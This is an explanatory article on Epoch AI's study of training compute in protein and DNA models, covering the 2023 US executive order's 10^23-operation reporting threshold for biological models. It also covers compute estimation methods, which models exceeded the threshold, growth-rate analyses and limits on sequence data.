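# Epoch AI's study of training compute in biological sequence models

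## The US reporting rule for biological models and the study that measured it

A biological sequence model is an AI model that learns mainly from protein, DNA or RNA sequences. Scientists use these models to predict the shapes of proteins and to design new ones. In October 2023, a US executive order required developers of the largest of these models to report to the federal government. The order set a compute threshold, a limit on training compute above which developers had to report. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Nicole Maug, Aidan O'Gara and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, a research group that keeps databases of AI models, then investigated which biological models exceeded the threshold. They published their results in 2024 as *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*.

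The unit throughout is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one arithmetic operation on numbers in a computer. (Engineers also use the word for a speed, in operations per second. Here it is always a count.)

### Sequences, and what models do with them

DNA can be written as a string of the letters A, C, G and T. Cells copy stretches of it into RNA, which has U in place of T, and then read the RNA three letters at a time. A triplet specifies one amino acid, and the cell joins the amino acids into a chain called a protein. There are 20 common amino acids, so a protein can also be written as a string, using a 20-letter alphabet and typically running to a few hundred letters. The chain folds by itself into a three-dimensional shape, usually within milliseconds, and the shape largely determines what the protein does.

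Protein sequence databases have grown so large because researchers can work out a protein's sequence from DNA without isolating the protein. According to Epoch AI, over 95% of the 252 million sequences in UniProtKB, one of the main databases, come from DNA. Protein shapes are much harder to get because researchers have to determine each one in a laboratory, and the Protein Data Bank holds only about 213,000 entries.

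Text models such as GPT learn from large numbers of unlabeled strings, and biologists borrowed the method. A protein language model reads a protein as a sequence of tokens, the units of data a model takes in, usually one per amino acid. In one kind of training, the developer hides some tokens and the model predicts them. In another, the model predicts the next token from the ones before it. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) calls these masked and autoregressive language modeling. Each wrong prediction leads to small changes in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

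Some of the resulting models do one job. AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, while ProGen generates new protein sequences to specification. Others, such as Ankh, learn a general-purpose representation, a numerical summary of a protein useful for many tasks. Users adapt these models by fine-tuning, which means training them further on a smaller, specific dataset. Models built for one job can also be adapted to another. Researchers turned AlphaFold 2 into a tool for predicting which mutations in human proteins disrupt their function.

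ESM3, a model from the company EvolutionaryScale, shows what design means in practice. A user can specify any part of a protein's sequence, structure and function, and the model fills in the rest. EvolutionaryScale reports in *ESM3* that it prompted the model with the structure of a few amino acids from the core of a natural fluorescent protein. Staff made and tested 96 of the model's candidates, picked a dim one that was very different from anything in nature, and had the model continue from it. A second batch of 96 included a protein about as bright as natural fluorescent proteins. It differed from its nearest known relative at 96 of 229 positions.

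Governments worry that the same ability could be used on a toxin or a virus. In its commentary on the order, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguished chatbots from biological design tools. A chatbot might help a malicious person gather information and make a plan. Biological design tools are AI tools of any size that help design or predict the behaviour of proteins, genomes or other biological agents. They might help someone design a new pathogen, or alter a known sequence just enough that a DNA supplier's screening no longer matches it to a prohibited one. The US government raised both of these dangers in a notice on GovInfo about chemical and biological AI models. EvolutionaryScale discusses data on viruses as a safety issue in its *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, which describes the small version of ESM3 that anyone can download.

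Researchers disagree about how much any of this would help a real attacker. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) divided a biological attack into seven steps and judged that ESM3 could plausibly make four of them easier. They call this assessment subjective. They also cite Peppin and colleagues (2025) for the opposite view, that today's biological tools are unlikely to add to real-world risk.

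### What the order required

The rule is in section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order gives the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies developing "potential dual-use foundation models" (Federal Register, 2023). Its legal basis is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defence.

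A company above the reporting threshold had to describe its training activity and plans, including the physical and digital security around them. It had to state who owned and held the model's weights (the trained parameters) and how it protected them. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find flaws or dangerous abilities, and describe what it had done about any problems they found.

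Section 4.2 required companies to report, but not to apply for a licence. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote guidance on red-teaming, companies had to report only the results of tests they had already chosen to run on a short list of subjects, the first of which was biological weapons. A developer that had never tested a protein model for misuse could apparently comply by reporting no results.

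The order left Commerce to define and update the technical conditions that determined which models the rule covered. Until Commerce defined them, the rule covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model trained "using primarily biological sequence data" with more than 10^23 operations, a threshold a thousand times lower.

The order also required owners of computing clusters to report those with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. Running at full capacity, a cluster of that size would take about eleven and a half days to reach the general reporting threshold, but under 17 minutes to reach the biological one.

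### A definition and a number that do not fit

Protein models fit poorly with the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, in section 3(k). The definition covers models that are trained on "broad data", have at least tens of billions of parameters, and are useful across a wide range of contexts. They must also perform at a high level, or be easily modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. A model trained only on amino acid sequences has not been trained on broad data in any ordinary sense. Most protein models are also too small. Meta's ESM2-15B was among the largest when Epoch AI did its survey, and its 15 billion parameters arguably fall short of "tens of billions".

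It is unclear whether a model had to meet the definition of a dual-use foundation model as well as exceed the compute threshold, or whether exceeding the threshold was enough. If both were required, the biological threshold would cover almost no models and serve little purpose. The interim clause refers to "any model", which favours the threshold alone, and Epoch AI read it that way. Commerce's later proposal can support either reading, because its preamble applies the duty to dual-use foundation models that meet the technical conditions, whereas its operative text covers any training run above the threshold.

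The biological clause is also loosely worded. The order doesn't define "primarily" or "biological sequence data", though it does define "integer operation" and "watermarking". ESM3, for example, was trained on protein structures and descriptions of function as well as sequences. Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Commerce that it supported a separate threshold for biological models but wanted a better definition.

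The order also doesn't explain why the number is 10^23, and no official reason appears to be on record. The timetable suggests that the number wasn't derived from a finished assessment of the danger. The reporting duty was due in 90 days, but the order gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate how AI might help people make biological and other weapons. It gave the Secretary of Defense 120 days only to sign a contract for a National Academies study of AI and biosecurity, which was to include models trained on biological data.

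In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler interpret both of the order's thresholds as designed to catch future models. Consistent with this, they write that as of July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model at the general threshold, and they cite Epoch AI's estimate that only one model had met the biological one. Setting a threshold just above the largest current models is a reasonable way to get early warning, but it gives no grounds for thinking that a protein model becomes dangerous at 10^23 operations and is harmless at 10^22.

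### From survey to revocation

Commerce acted through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which normally surveys defence suppliers and administers export controls. On January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, BIS issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. BIS (2024) later called the survey a pilot.

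The permanent version appeared as a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11. Each quarter, companies would notify BIS of any training run above the threshold that they had under way or planned for the next six months, and would then have 30 days to answer its questions. The proposal kept the general threshold at 10^26 operations. It also specified, as the order had not, that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. The rule would have bound only US persons and organisations, but its definition of "company" included universities, which matters because academic groups build many of the models in this field. BIS expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds for models and clusters.

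BIS gave biological models one sentence, saying it would address them, at the lower threshold of 10^23, in "a separate survey". The proposed regulation itself contains no threshold for biological models.

There is no public trace of that survey. This is only weak evidence that BIS never issued it, since BIS can send surveys directly to companies and must keep the answers confidential. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office, through Executive Order 14148, according to a note to the US Code reproduced by CustomsMobile. The September rule was still a proposal by then, and the reporting threshold for biological models had lasted a little under fifteen months.

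A form of federal review returned in June 2026, when Trump signed an order on advanced AI and security. According to the biosecurity newsletter *Five Things* (mattsbiodefense, 2026), developers of frontier models can choose to give government agencies 30 days to review a new model before its public release.

ESM3 was the obvious test case for the 2023 order while it was in force. EvolutionaryScale launched the model on June 25, 2024 (Amazon, *EvolutionaryScale launches with ESM3 a milestone AI model for biology*, 2024), between the January survey and the September proposal. The company said it used more than 10^24 FLOP to train ESM3, well over the reporting threshold for biological models, and believed that no biological model had ever been trained with more. In its announcement, EvolutionaryScale promised to evaluate the risks of its models before public deployment and to keep people in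 government, policy and civil society informed, but it did not mention the executive order. This general promise to keep officials informed is weaker than section 4.2, which called for specific information about security, weights and test results.

### The study

Maug, O'Gara and Besiroglu applied the interim test as written. It covers models trained mainly on biological sequences using more than 10^23 operations. To apply it, they compiled a list of nearly a hundred models, noting each one's training data, its intended tasks and whether the developers had released the weights. They also catalogued 30 sequence datasets. They estimated that the main public databases together held about 7 billion distinct protein sequences, nearly ten times what the largest training runs had used.

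Epoch AI's researchers collected popular open protein language models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They also searched published surveys of protein language models and the leaderboards and papers of common benchmarks, such as ProteinGym, which tests how well a model predicts the effects of mutations. They added notable entries from CASP12 and CASP13, two rounds of a protein structure prediction contest, to show the state of the field before AlphaFold 2's breakthrough at CASP14 in 2020.

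This method is good at finding models that are famous, published and free to download. It would miss a model that a company had trained and kept private, which is the kind a reporting rule would be most useful for revealing. It also leans towards proteins, because most of the benchmarks and surveys concern them, so DNA and RNA models are probably underrepresented. The study's chart of training compute shows 46 systems, roughly half the total on the list. These limitations matter little for whether any known model exceeded the reporting threshold, since very large models tend to attract attention. They matter more for a growth rate, which depends on which smaller models the sample includes.

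Epoch AI's later study, *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, identified 1,196 models by searching academic databases and preprint servers and filtering the results with language models. Its database covers more kinds of biological tool and more recent releases than the first list, so the difference in size isn't a measure of how many models the first list missed.

Maug and her co-authors drew three main conclusions from the 2024 list. First, one protein language model, xTrimoPGLM-100B, exceeded the biological threshold by a factor of six. Its developers were Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap Research, so a duty on US companies would not have covered it. Second, the training compute of biological sequence models had grown 8 to 10 times a year over the previous six years. Third, the word "primarily" left a possible gap for models trained on biological sequences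 together with a larger amount of other data, such as text. These mixed-data models could train on a great deal of biological data without being subject to the lower threshold.

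## Estimating a model's training compute and comparing it with the threshold

Some developers publish how much computation they used to train a model. Others publish only the model's size and data, or the chips it ran on, so outsiders have to estimate the computation. For its 2024 study, Epoch AI used two methods that Sevilla, Heim and colleagues described in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022). The first, the operation count, adds up the arithmetic operations that training requires, and the second, the hardware estimate, calculates the total from the chips used and the training time. Both methods go back to a 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI.

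### Counting the operations

A language model consists mostly of large tables of parameters. When the model reads a token, the computer multiplies each parameter by an input value and adds the product to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. This calculation, the forward pass, ends in a prediction. The backward pass then works out how to change the parameters to make the prediction better. It needs about twice as many operations, because the computer calculates two things for each layer of the model: how the error depends on the layer's parameters, and how it depends on the layer's inputs. That adds four operations per parameter, for a total of six:

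training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens read

Updating the parameters also takes some arithmetic. According to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, the amount is usually small enough to ignore, because developers tend to update the parameters only once per large batch of data.

xTrimoPGLM-100B has about 100 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 1 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23 operations, six times the threshold. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *xTrimoPGLM*, the paper on the model, reached 6.2 × 10^23 by adding up the matrix multiplications layer by layer. Most of the small difference comes from attention, the step in which the model compares tokens with one another. These comparisons take operations but have no parameters of their own, so the formula misses them. Here they make up only about 3% of the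 total.

The result also depends on whether a multiplication and the addition that follows it count as one operation or two. Epoch AI counts two, as chip makers usually do when they advertise a chip's peak speed. Some authors, and some of the software that measures computation, count one, which halves the total. xTrimoPGLM-100B is over the threshold either way, but a model at 1.5 × 10^23 operations by Epoch AI's count would fall below it if each pair counted as one.

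The formula assumes that a model uses each parameter once per token, which isn't true of every design. AlphaFold 2, for example, keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids in the protein and applies the same parameters to every entry. A protein of 300 amino acids has 90,000 pairs, so the model uses many of its parameters far more often than the formula assumes. AlphaFold 2 also passes its output back through the same network several times. Chen and colleagues built a similar structure predictor and randomly varied the number of repeats during training, from none to three. Multiplying parameters by tokens would badly underestimate the compute of such a model.

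The formula can also overestimate compute. ProtT5-XXL, a protein language model, has 11 billion parameters and was trained on about 1 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6.9 × 10^22 operations. Chen and colleagues calculated 3.7 × 10^22. The formula's figure is higher probably because ProtT5-XXL consists of two networks, and each token goes through only one of them.

### Working back from the hardware

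If a developer hasn't published enough about the design or the data, an analyst can use the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can do per second under ideal conditions. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chip reaches in practice. It's always below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI suggests assuming 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks, but the figures it collected from real projects range from 25% to over 60%.

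Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools*, applied this method to RoseTTAFold, an open-source model with 130 million parameters that predicts protein structures. Its developers trained it for four weeks on eight V100s, an older Nvidia chip. Assuming a generous 62% utilisation, Moulange and colleagues estimated that training took at most 3.7 × 10^20 operations, about 1/270 of the threshold.

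That upper limit depends on which peak speed one uses. Their result implies about 31 trillion operations per second, the V100's peak for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. The chip also has special units for multiplying matrices, which are about four times as fast. If RoseTTAFold's developers made full use of them, the upper limit would be about 1.5 × 10^21 operations. The model would still be far below the threshold, but for a model closer to it, the choice of peak speed could determine whether the estimate exceeds the threshold.

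xTrimoPGLM-100B is a useful test because Chen and colleagues published enough to try both methods. They used 96 servers with eight Nvidia A100 chips each, 768 chips in all, from January 18 to June 30, 2023. An A100 can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so over 163 days the cluster could have done about 3.4 × 10^24 operations at peak speed. The operation count gave 6 × 10^23. The two figures agree only if utilisation averaged about 18%.

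This is low, but there are plausible reasons for it. Chen and colleagues report numerous hardware failures early in the run, and the dates include any time the chips were idle. Training also collapsed when they switched from one objective to the next, until they found a way to switch more gradually.

The chips probably also did more arithmetic than the count includes. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. This can add a whole forward pass, which raises the 6 in the formula to 8. Chen and colleagues left this recomputation out of their count, although their list of training settings shows they switched it on. Including it raises the total to about 8 × 10^23 and utilisation to about 25%, the figure Epoch AI cites for GPT-3.

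An analyst who knew only the chips and the dates, and assumed the usual 30% utilization, would have estimated 1.0 × 10^24 operations, which is too high by a factor of about 1.7. An error of that size is tolerable for a model at six times the threshold, but it could put a model near the threshold on the wrong side. Epoch AI therefore prefers to count operations when it has the information.

Neither method accounts for training that continues after the figures are published. Epoch AI noted that the developers were still training xTrimoPGLM as of the July 2023 version of its paper, so it described the model as at least six times over the threshold. The later version by Chen and colleagues still gives 1 trillion tokens and an end date of June 30, so the published total doesn't seem to include any further training.

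### Unique tokens and tokens read

The easiest mistake with the formula is to enter the size of the dataset instead of the total number of tokens processed during training. Developers often train on the same data several times, and each pass uses as much compute as the last.

Counting only unique tokens would understate ESM3's training compute by more than half. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2024) gives the largest version 98 billion parameters and 771 billion unique tokens. Multiplying these together and then by six gives 4.5 × 10^23 operations, but the paper reports 1.07 × 10^24. Dividing that total by six and by the number of parameters gives about 1.8 trillion training tokens, which means the model was trained on each unique token an average of 2.4 times.

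That average is only rough. According to the ESM3 supplement, the developers grouped similar proteins into clusters, then picked a cluster at random and a protein from it, so the model could train on one protein many times and never on another. They also made artificial sequences for known and predicted structures. ESM3 merges the sequence, structure and function tokens at each position before most of the computation, so the dataset may contain more tokens than the number of positions the model had to process.

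For xTrimoPGLM-100B, the same mistake would be even larger. Its dataset contains about 200 billion unique tokens, and training used each one about five times on average. An analyst who counted only the unique tokens would get 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP and conclude that the model had barely crossed the threshold.

### What 10^23 operations cost

Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100, has a peak speed of about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40% utilisation, one H100 would need about 70,000 hours to do 10^23 operations. A thousand H100s could finish in about three days, and a server with eight could finish in about a year. Assuming an illustrative price of $3 per chip-hour, the computation would cost about $210,000.

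Older chips and lower utilisation make reaching the threshold much more expensive. Training xTrimoPGLM-100B took about 3 million A100-hours, or 500,000 for every 10^23 operations. At $2 an hour, those 500,000 hours would cost $1 million. Moulange and colleagues estimated that training RoseTTAFold cost about $10,000, using Google's prices for V100s in September 2023. At the same cost per operation, reaching the threshold would cost about $2.7 million.

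In its later survey of biological models, Epoch AI put the cost of a run of 10^24 operations in the "high millions of dollars". At the same rate, a run of 10^23 operations would cost a tenth of that, which is close to the A100 figure and several times the H100 figure. All these amounts cover only the final training run, not salaries or failed experiments.

### Which models are over the threshold

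The table compares the best-documented models with the threshold of 10^23 operations.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens read | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of threshold | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoseTTAFold | 130 million | not used | at most 3.7 × 10^20 | 0.004 | hardware estimate |
| ESM2-15B | 15 billion | 864 billion | 5.1–7.8 × 10^22 | 0.5–0.8 | operation count |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 100 billion | 1 trillion | 6.2 × 10^23 | 6 | operation count |
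| ESM3 (largest) | 98 billion | about 1.8 trillion (implied) | 1.07 × 10^24 | 11 | developer's figure |
| Evo 2 | 40 billion | 9.3 trillion | about 2.2 × 10^24 | 22 | operation count |
| ESMC | not stated | not stated | not stated | unknown | none possible |

Besides xTrimoPGLM-100B, which exceeded the threshold, Epoch AI's 2024 study found over a dozen models within a factor of ten of it. Galactica-120B, a language model, also took more than 10^23 operations to train, but the study didn't count it as a second model above the threshold because biological data made up only a minority of its training data.

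The number of models near the threshold is less certain than the number above it. Epoch AI put ProtBERT, an earlier protein language model, at 10^22 operations or more, just within a factor of ten of the threshold, but Chen and colleagues calculated 7.6 × 10^21, which would put it just outside that range.

ESM2-15B is the only model in the table that a change of method could move across the threshold. Chen and colleagues give its training compute as 5.1 × 10^22 operations, but the formula gives 7.8 × 10^22 from the parameters and tokens they list, and they don't explain the difference. If Meta also used recomputation, the higher figure would rise to about 1.04 × 10^23. The order set its limit in operations without mentioning recomputation, so the model might have been slightly over the limit if the order is read literally. xTrimoPGLM-100B, ESM3 and Evo 2 are far enough above the threshold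 that no plausible error would bring them below it.

ESM3 and Evo 2 came out after the study. Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, has fewer than half as many parameters as ESM3 but used about twice as much compute because its developers trained it on 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single letter of DNA.

The obvious candidate for a larger model in 2026 is ESMC, a protein language model that Biohub (2026), a non-profit research organisation, released on May 27. Biohub announced that it had trained ESMC on about 2.8 billion sequences, but did not give the number of parameters, tokens or operations. At Epoch AI's average of 200 amino acids per sequence, one pass through the data would be about 560 billion tokens. ESMC would then need about 30 billion parameters to reach the threshold, or about 10 billion with three passes.

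That leaves three biological models known to be over the threshold, but there may be more. In its later survey, Epoch AI had compute estimates for only a small subset of the models and little insight into those that biotech and drug companies build for their own use.

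## Measuring how fast training compute grows

The number of models a fixed threshold covers depends on how fast developers increase their training compute. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train biological sequence models was growing by a factor of 8 to 10 each year. At that rate, if the largest models in a field were trained with a tenth of the threshold compute, the field's largest models would cross the threshold in about a year. Epoch AI's later data suggest much slower growth.

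### The 2024 estimate

Epoch AI plotted the logarithm of training compute against publication date for 46 models from 2018 to 2023. Growth by a constant factor each year appears as a straight line on such a chart, and the slope gives the factor.

The points were too scattered for one line to fit them well, because some groups trained tiny models in the same year that others trained huge ones. Epoch AI therefore dropped the bottom 20% of models by training compute within each 365-day period, then fitted an exponential to the rest. It saw no principled way to choose the cutoff, so it repeated the calculation with 30% and 40%. Estimated growth ranged from 8.7 to 10.4 times a year, so compute doubled every three and a half to four months.

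With the filter, the growth rate describes the larger models published each year rather than the typical one, and larger models matter more for a threshold. Filtering within each year was sensible because a single cutoff for the whole period would have removed mostly old models and, among early models, kept only the unusually large ones, which would have made growth look slower.

Filtering can also raise the estimated growth rate. If the gap between small and large models widens over time, removing each year's smallest models raises the later part of the trend line more than the earlier part. The gap could easily widen as more university groups start training small models. Epoch AI gives no unfiltered rate, so it's hard to tell how large this effect was.

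The range of 8.7 to 10.4 shows only how much the estimate depends on the cutoff, and isn't a confidence interval. The fits share most of their models, so they were bound to give similar results. Removing 40% of the 46 models leaves about 28, or roughly five a year. If those 28 were spread evenly over five and a half years, multiplying the last one's training compute by ten would raise the growth rate by about 9%, from 9 times a year to nearly 10. xTrimoPGLM-100B came out near the end of the period and used about ten times as much compute as ESM2-15B, so it alone could account for about half the width of the published range.

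Epoch AI calls the growth rate for biological models comparable to that for language models in its main text, but "notably faster" in an appendix. The main text has better support. A footnote puts growth at about 10 times a year for language models, 5 for frontier models of all kinds and 4 for vision models. The appendix cites an older Epoch AI analysis, which may explain the discrepancy.

Epoch AI noted that xTrimoPGLM-100B was roughly the scale of GPT-3, a language model from three years earlier. If training compute grew at the same rate in both fields, biological models would stay about three years behind, and they would catch up only if their compute grew faster.

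### The 2025 reanalysis

In 2025, Villalobos and Atanasov announced that Epoch AI had expanded its dataset to more than 360 biological models. They described rapid growth in compute and dataset size from 2017 to 2021, followed by a relative slowdown. Epoch AI measured the slowdown in a separate analysis of 361 models, 163 of which had compute estimates.

Epoch AI first separated 66 protein language models (a group that also included DNA and RNA models) from 97 protein models it called specialised, which predict a particular property such as a protein's structure. The largest language models used about ten times as much compute as the largest specialised ones, so combining the groups can make compute appear to grow faster than it did in either one. This could have affected the 2024 sample because it included early structure predictors. If a sample shifted entirely from specialised models to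 language models over six years, the tenfold gap would multiply the apparent growth rate by about 1.5, so growth of 6 times a year within each group would look like 9 times a year. The actual shift was only partial, so the effect was smaller.

Next, Epoch AI kept only the models that were among the four largest in their group when they came out, which left 18 language models and 17 specialised ones. This filter is much stricter than the 2024 one. But the fitted line can miss a recent stall, because a period in which nobody trains a large model adds no points to the chart.

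Epoch AI also compared a straight line with a line that could bend once. It tried placing the bend in every month that left at least five models on each side. For protein language models, the best fit bent in May 2021, after which training compute grew 3.7-fold a year (confidence interval 2.0 to 6.0). For specialised models, it bent in May 2022, after which compute grew 2.2-fold a year (1.1 to 7.4).

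A line that can bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so a better fit alone doesn't prove that growth slowed. Epoch AI compared the two using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that falls as the fit improves and rises with each extra parameter, so lower is better. Allowing a bend lowered the score by 2.09 for protein language models and 6.67 for specialised models. By the usual conversion, those differences correspond to odds of about 3 to 1 and 28 to 1 in favour of a bend.

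Even these odds depend heavily on which models are in the sample. Epoch AI resampled its data 1,000 times with replacement and repeated the analysis on each sample. The 90% confidence interval for the change in BIC ran from −37.04 to +4.18 for protein language models and from −39.0 to +4.05 for specialised models. Both intervals include zero, which would mean no improvement, so the data don't rule out steady growth without a slowdown.

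The results also depend on how many of the largest models Epoch AI keeps:

| Models kept | Protein language models: growth per year after the bend | Specialised protein models: growth per year after the bend |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 4.0 (2.0–7.5), from May 2021 | 2.3 (1.3–4.4), from December 2020 |
| Top 4 | 3.7 (2.0–6.0), from May 2021 | 2.2 (1.1–7.4), from May 2022 |
| Top 10 | 2.7 (0.7–8.3), from September 2021 | 4.3 (0.3–22), from December 2022 |

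Epoch AI kept the four largest models as a compromise. Keeping only the largest left 11 data points per group, and keeping ten brought in models far from the frontier. For protein language models, all three intervals lie below 8.7, the bottom of the 2024 range. This is fairly good evidence that their recent growth was slower than the 2024 estimate, provided there was a bend in the trend. The evidence for specialised models is much weaker. With the top ten, the interval runs from a decline of more than two-thirds a year to 22-fold annual growth.

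Errors in individual compute estimates matter more in such small samples. In Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation*, even a "confident" estimate has a 90% chance of being within a factor of three of the true value. If ten models were spread evenly over the three and a half years after the bend, a threefold error in the last one would change a growth rate of 3.7 times a year to about 3.2 or 4.3.

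Missing models are a smaller concern. Epoch AI searched the literature systematically from 2020 onwards but included only well-known models from before then. Even so, it thinks it is unlikely to have missed any models far above the trend.

### What the growth rates predicted for 2026

Epoch AI wrote in 2024 that readers could extrapolate from its analysis, but it published no forecast of its own. A simple one starts from xTrimoPGLM-100B, at 6 × 10^23 FLOP in mid-2023, and applies three years of growth at 9 times a year:

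6 × 10^23 × 9^3 ≈ 4 × 10^26

A biological model of that size would have exceeded even the executive order's general threshold of 10^26. If training compute grows 3.7 times a year, the forecast for mid-2026 is 3 × 10^25.

The largest known models used far less training compute than either forecast predicts. Epoch AI's February 2026 report found training compute ranging from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP, with the largest biology-specific runs two orders of magnitude below frontier AI training. The largest model with a known figure is Evo 2, at about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and it dates from February 2025, according to the Arc Institute's *Evo 2: One Year Later*. The forecast that assumes growth of 9 times a year is therefore about 200 times too high, and the one that assumes 3.7 times a year is about 14 times too high. Biohub's ESMC has no published compute figure, but it can't plausibly close the gap, because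 with one pass through its training data it would need about 9 trillion parameters to reach even the lower forecast.

These comparisons exaggerate the error in the growth rates because they start from an outlier. A growth rate fitted to many large models describes how fast training compute is rising across the group. Applying it to the model trained with the most compute assumes that its lead will last, but a single ambitious project may be years ahead of the rest.

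A fairer starting point is 6 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly the compute of ESM2-15B. Growth of 3.7 times a year would raise that to 3 × 10^24 in three years, close to Evo 2's compute. The match is partly luck, since the starting point is a matter of choice, but no reasonable starting point makes the higher rate fit. To reach Evo 2's level by growing 9 times a year, the field would have had to start from 3 × 10^21 in mid-2023, and Epoch AI had already found more than a dozen models above 10^22.

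### Whether the data ran out

One possible reason for the slowdown is a shortage of sequences to train on. In its 2026 report, Epoch AI judged that data availability and quality seemed to limit progress more than compute did.

The 2024 study allows a rough calculation of the limit. Epoch AI added up the main protein databases, leaving out the overlaps it knew of, and got 7.1 to 7.5 billion sequences. It assumed an average of 200 amino acids per sequence and one token per amino acid:

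7 × 10^9 × 200 = 1.4 × 10^12 tokens

The average of 200 amino acids is reasonable for this mixture because many of the 7 billion sequences come from DNA in soil or seawater samples and are only fragments of proteins. The dataset built for *Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) comes mostly from such samples, and its 939 million sequences average 207 amino acids. *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?* (Serrano, Ciudad and Molina, 2024) uses a higher average of 325, but for a more selective database.

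For text, a common rule is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, which *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) supports with experiments on small language models. At that ratio, one pass through the stock of 1.4 trillion tokens would suit a model with 70 billion parameters. Training it would take 6 × 7 × 10^10 × 1.4 × 10^12 ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 operations, about as many as xTrimoPGLM-100B used in 2023. At the same ratio, a run of 4 × 10^26 operations would need about 38 trillion tokens, 27 times the stock.

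New sequences arrive too slowly to close that gap. Between 2022 and 2023, growth in the study's databases ranged from 6.5% (experimentally determined protein structures) to 31% (DNA sequences). MGnify, the largest protein source, grew by 20%. If developers keep the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, compute rises with the square of the data, so 20% more data supports only 1.44 times as much compute, and 31% more supports only 1.7 times as much.

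The usable stock may also be smaller than 1.4 trillion tokens, because many sequences are nearly identical. Cheng and colleagues estimated that several large databases would yield at least 600 billion tokens after grouping sequences that are at least 90% alike. At 20 tokens per parameter, 600 billion tokens would support a training run of about 1.1 × 10^23 operations, just above the biological threshold.

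Profluent's *Introducing ProGen3* (2025) describes a model that used nearly all the available data. Profluent, a protein design company, collected 3.4 billion full-length proteins containing 1.1 trillion tokens, then trained a 46-billion-parameter model on 1.5 trillion tokens. The model is sparse (it uses only some of its parameters for each token), and Profluent reports a fourfold speed-up from this. If the speed-up reflects a fourfold saving in arithmetic, training took only about 10^23 operations.

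### Does the text ratio apply to proteins?

Cheng and colleagues trained over 300 protein models, the largest with 10.7 billion parameters, to find the best balance of model size and data for a given amount of compute. By their formulas, a model that predicts the next amino acid and is trained on 1.4 trillion tokens should have about 75 billion parameters and take 6 to 7 × 10^23 operations to train. That is about 19 tokens per parameter, very close to the ratio for text.

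The agreement is partly a coincidence, because the best ratio of tokens to parameters in these formulas falls as compute rises. At 10^21 operations, the largest budget Cheng and colleagues used to fit the formulas, the best ratio is about 52.

Masked models, which fill in hidden amino acids, seem to need much less data. For every tenfold increase in compute, Cheng and colleagues recommend making a masked model six times larger but giving it only 1.7 times as much data. Their formulas imply that 1.4 trillion tokens would be enough for a model with about 3 trillion parameters and a run of 2.5 × 10^25 operations. That run is 25,000 times larger than the budgets they fitted, so the exact number means little, but the estimate suggests that the limit calculated from the text ratio may not apply to masked models.

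Serrano and colleagues found the opposite pattern for masked models, with the best amount of data growing much faster than the best model size. If they're right, data would run out sooner. But their evidence is weaker. Their largest model had 650 million parameters, and they concluded that they could learn little from their fits about the effect of model size or data. By another of their calculations, the best model for a budget of 10^17 operations has 50 billion parameters, but that budget would be enough to train it on only about 1,000 proteins.

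Developers can also train on the same data more than once. When Cheng and colleagues trained models for 200 billion tokens on a dataset of only 15 billion, larger next-token models gained little and a large masked model began to memorise its training data. About five passes through a bigger dataset worked much better. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained that way predicted unfamiliar proteins nearly as well as a 10.7-billion-parameter model trained with the same compute for about 1.4 passes. If five passes through the full stock were as useful as new data, the text ratio would allow a run of about 1.5 × 10^25 operations, well above the training compute of any known biological model.

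DNA data leaves still more room for training compute to grow. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues assembled 8.8 trillion letters of DNA after removing redundant sequences. A letter of DNA carries less information than an amino acid, which takes three letters to specify. Still, at 20 tokens per parameter, this dataset would support about 2.3 × 10^25 operations, ten times the amount used to train Evo 2. Evo 2 had about 230 training tokens per parameter, so its developers could have used far more compute on the same data by training a larger model.

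The timing also makes a simple shortage of sequences unlikely. The best-fitting bend for protein language models is in 2021, but by early 2024 the largest training runs had used only about a tenth of the known protein sequences. A shortage of good data is more plausible. Meta trained its ESM-2 models for about 45 passes on a filtered set of 65 million sequences, although billions were available. In earlier tests, filtered sets had given better results than a fuller database.

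Cost is another likely reason, because universities build most of the published models. At Epoch AI's estimated cost per operation, a run of 4 × 10^26 operations would cost billions of dollars.

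## Judging whether a compute threshold catches the models that matter

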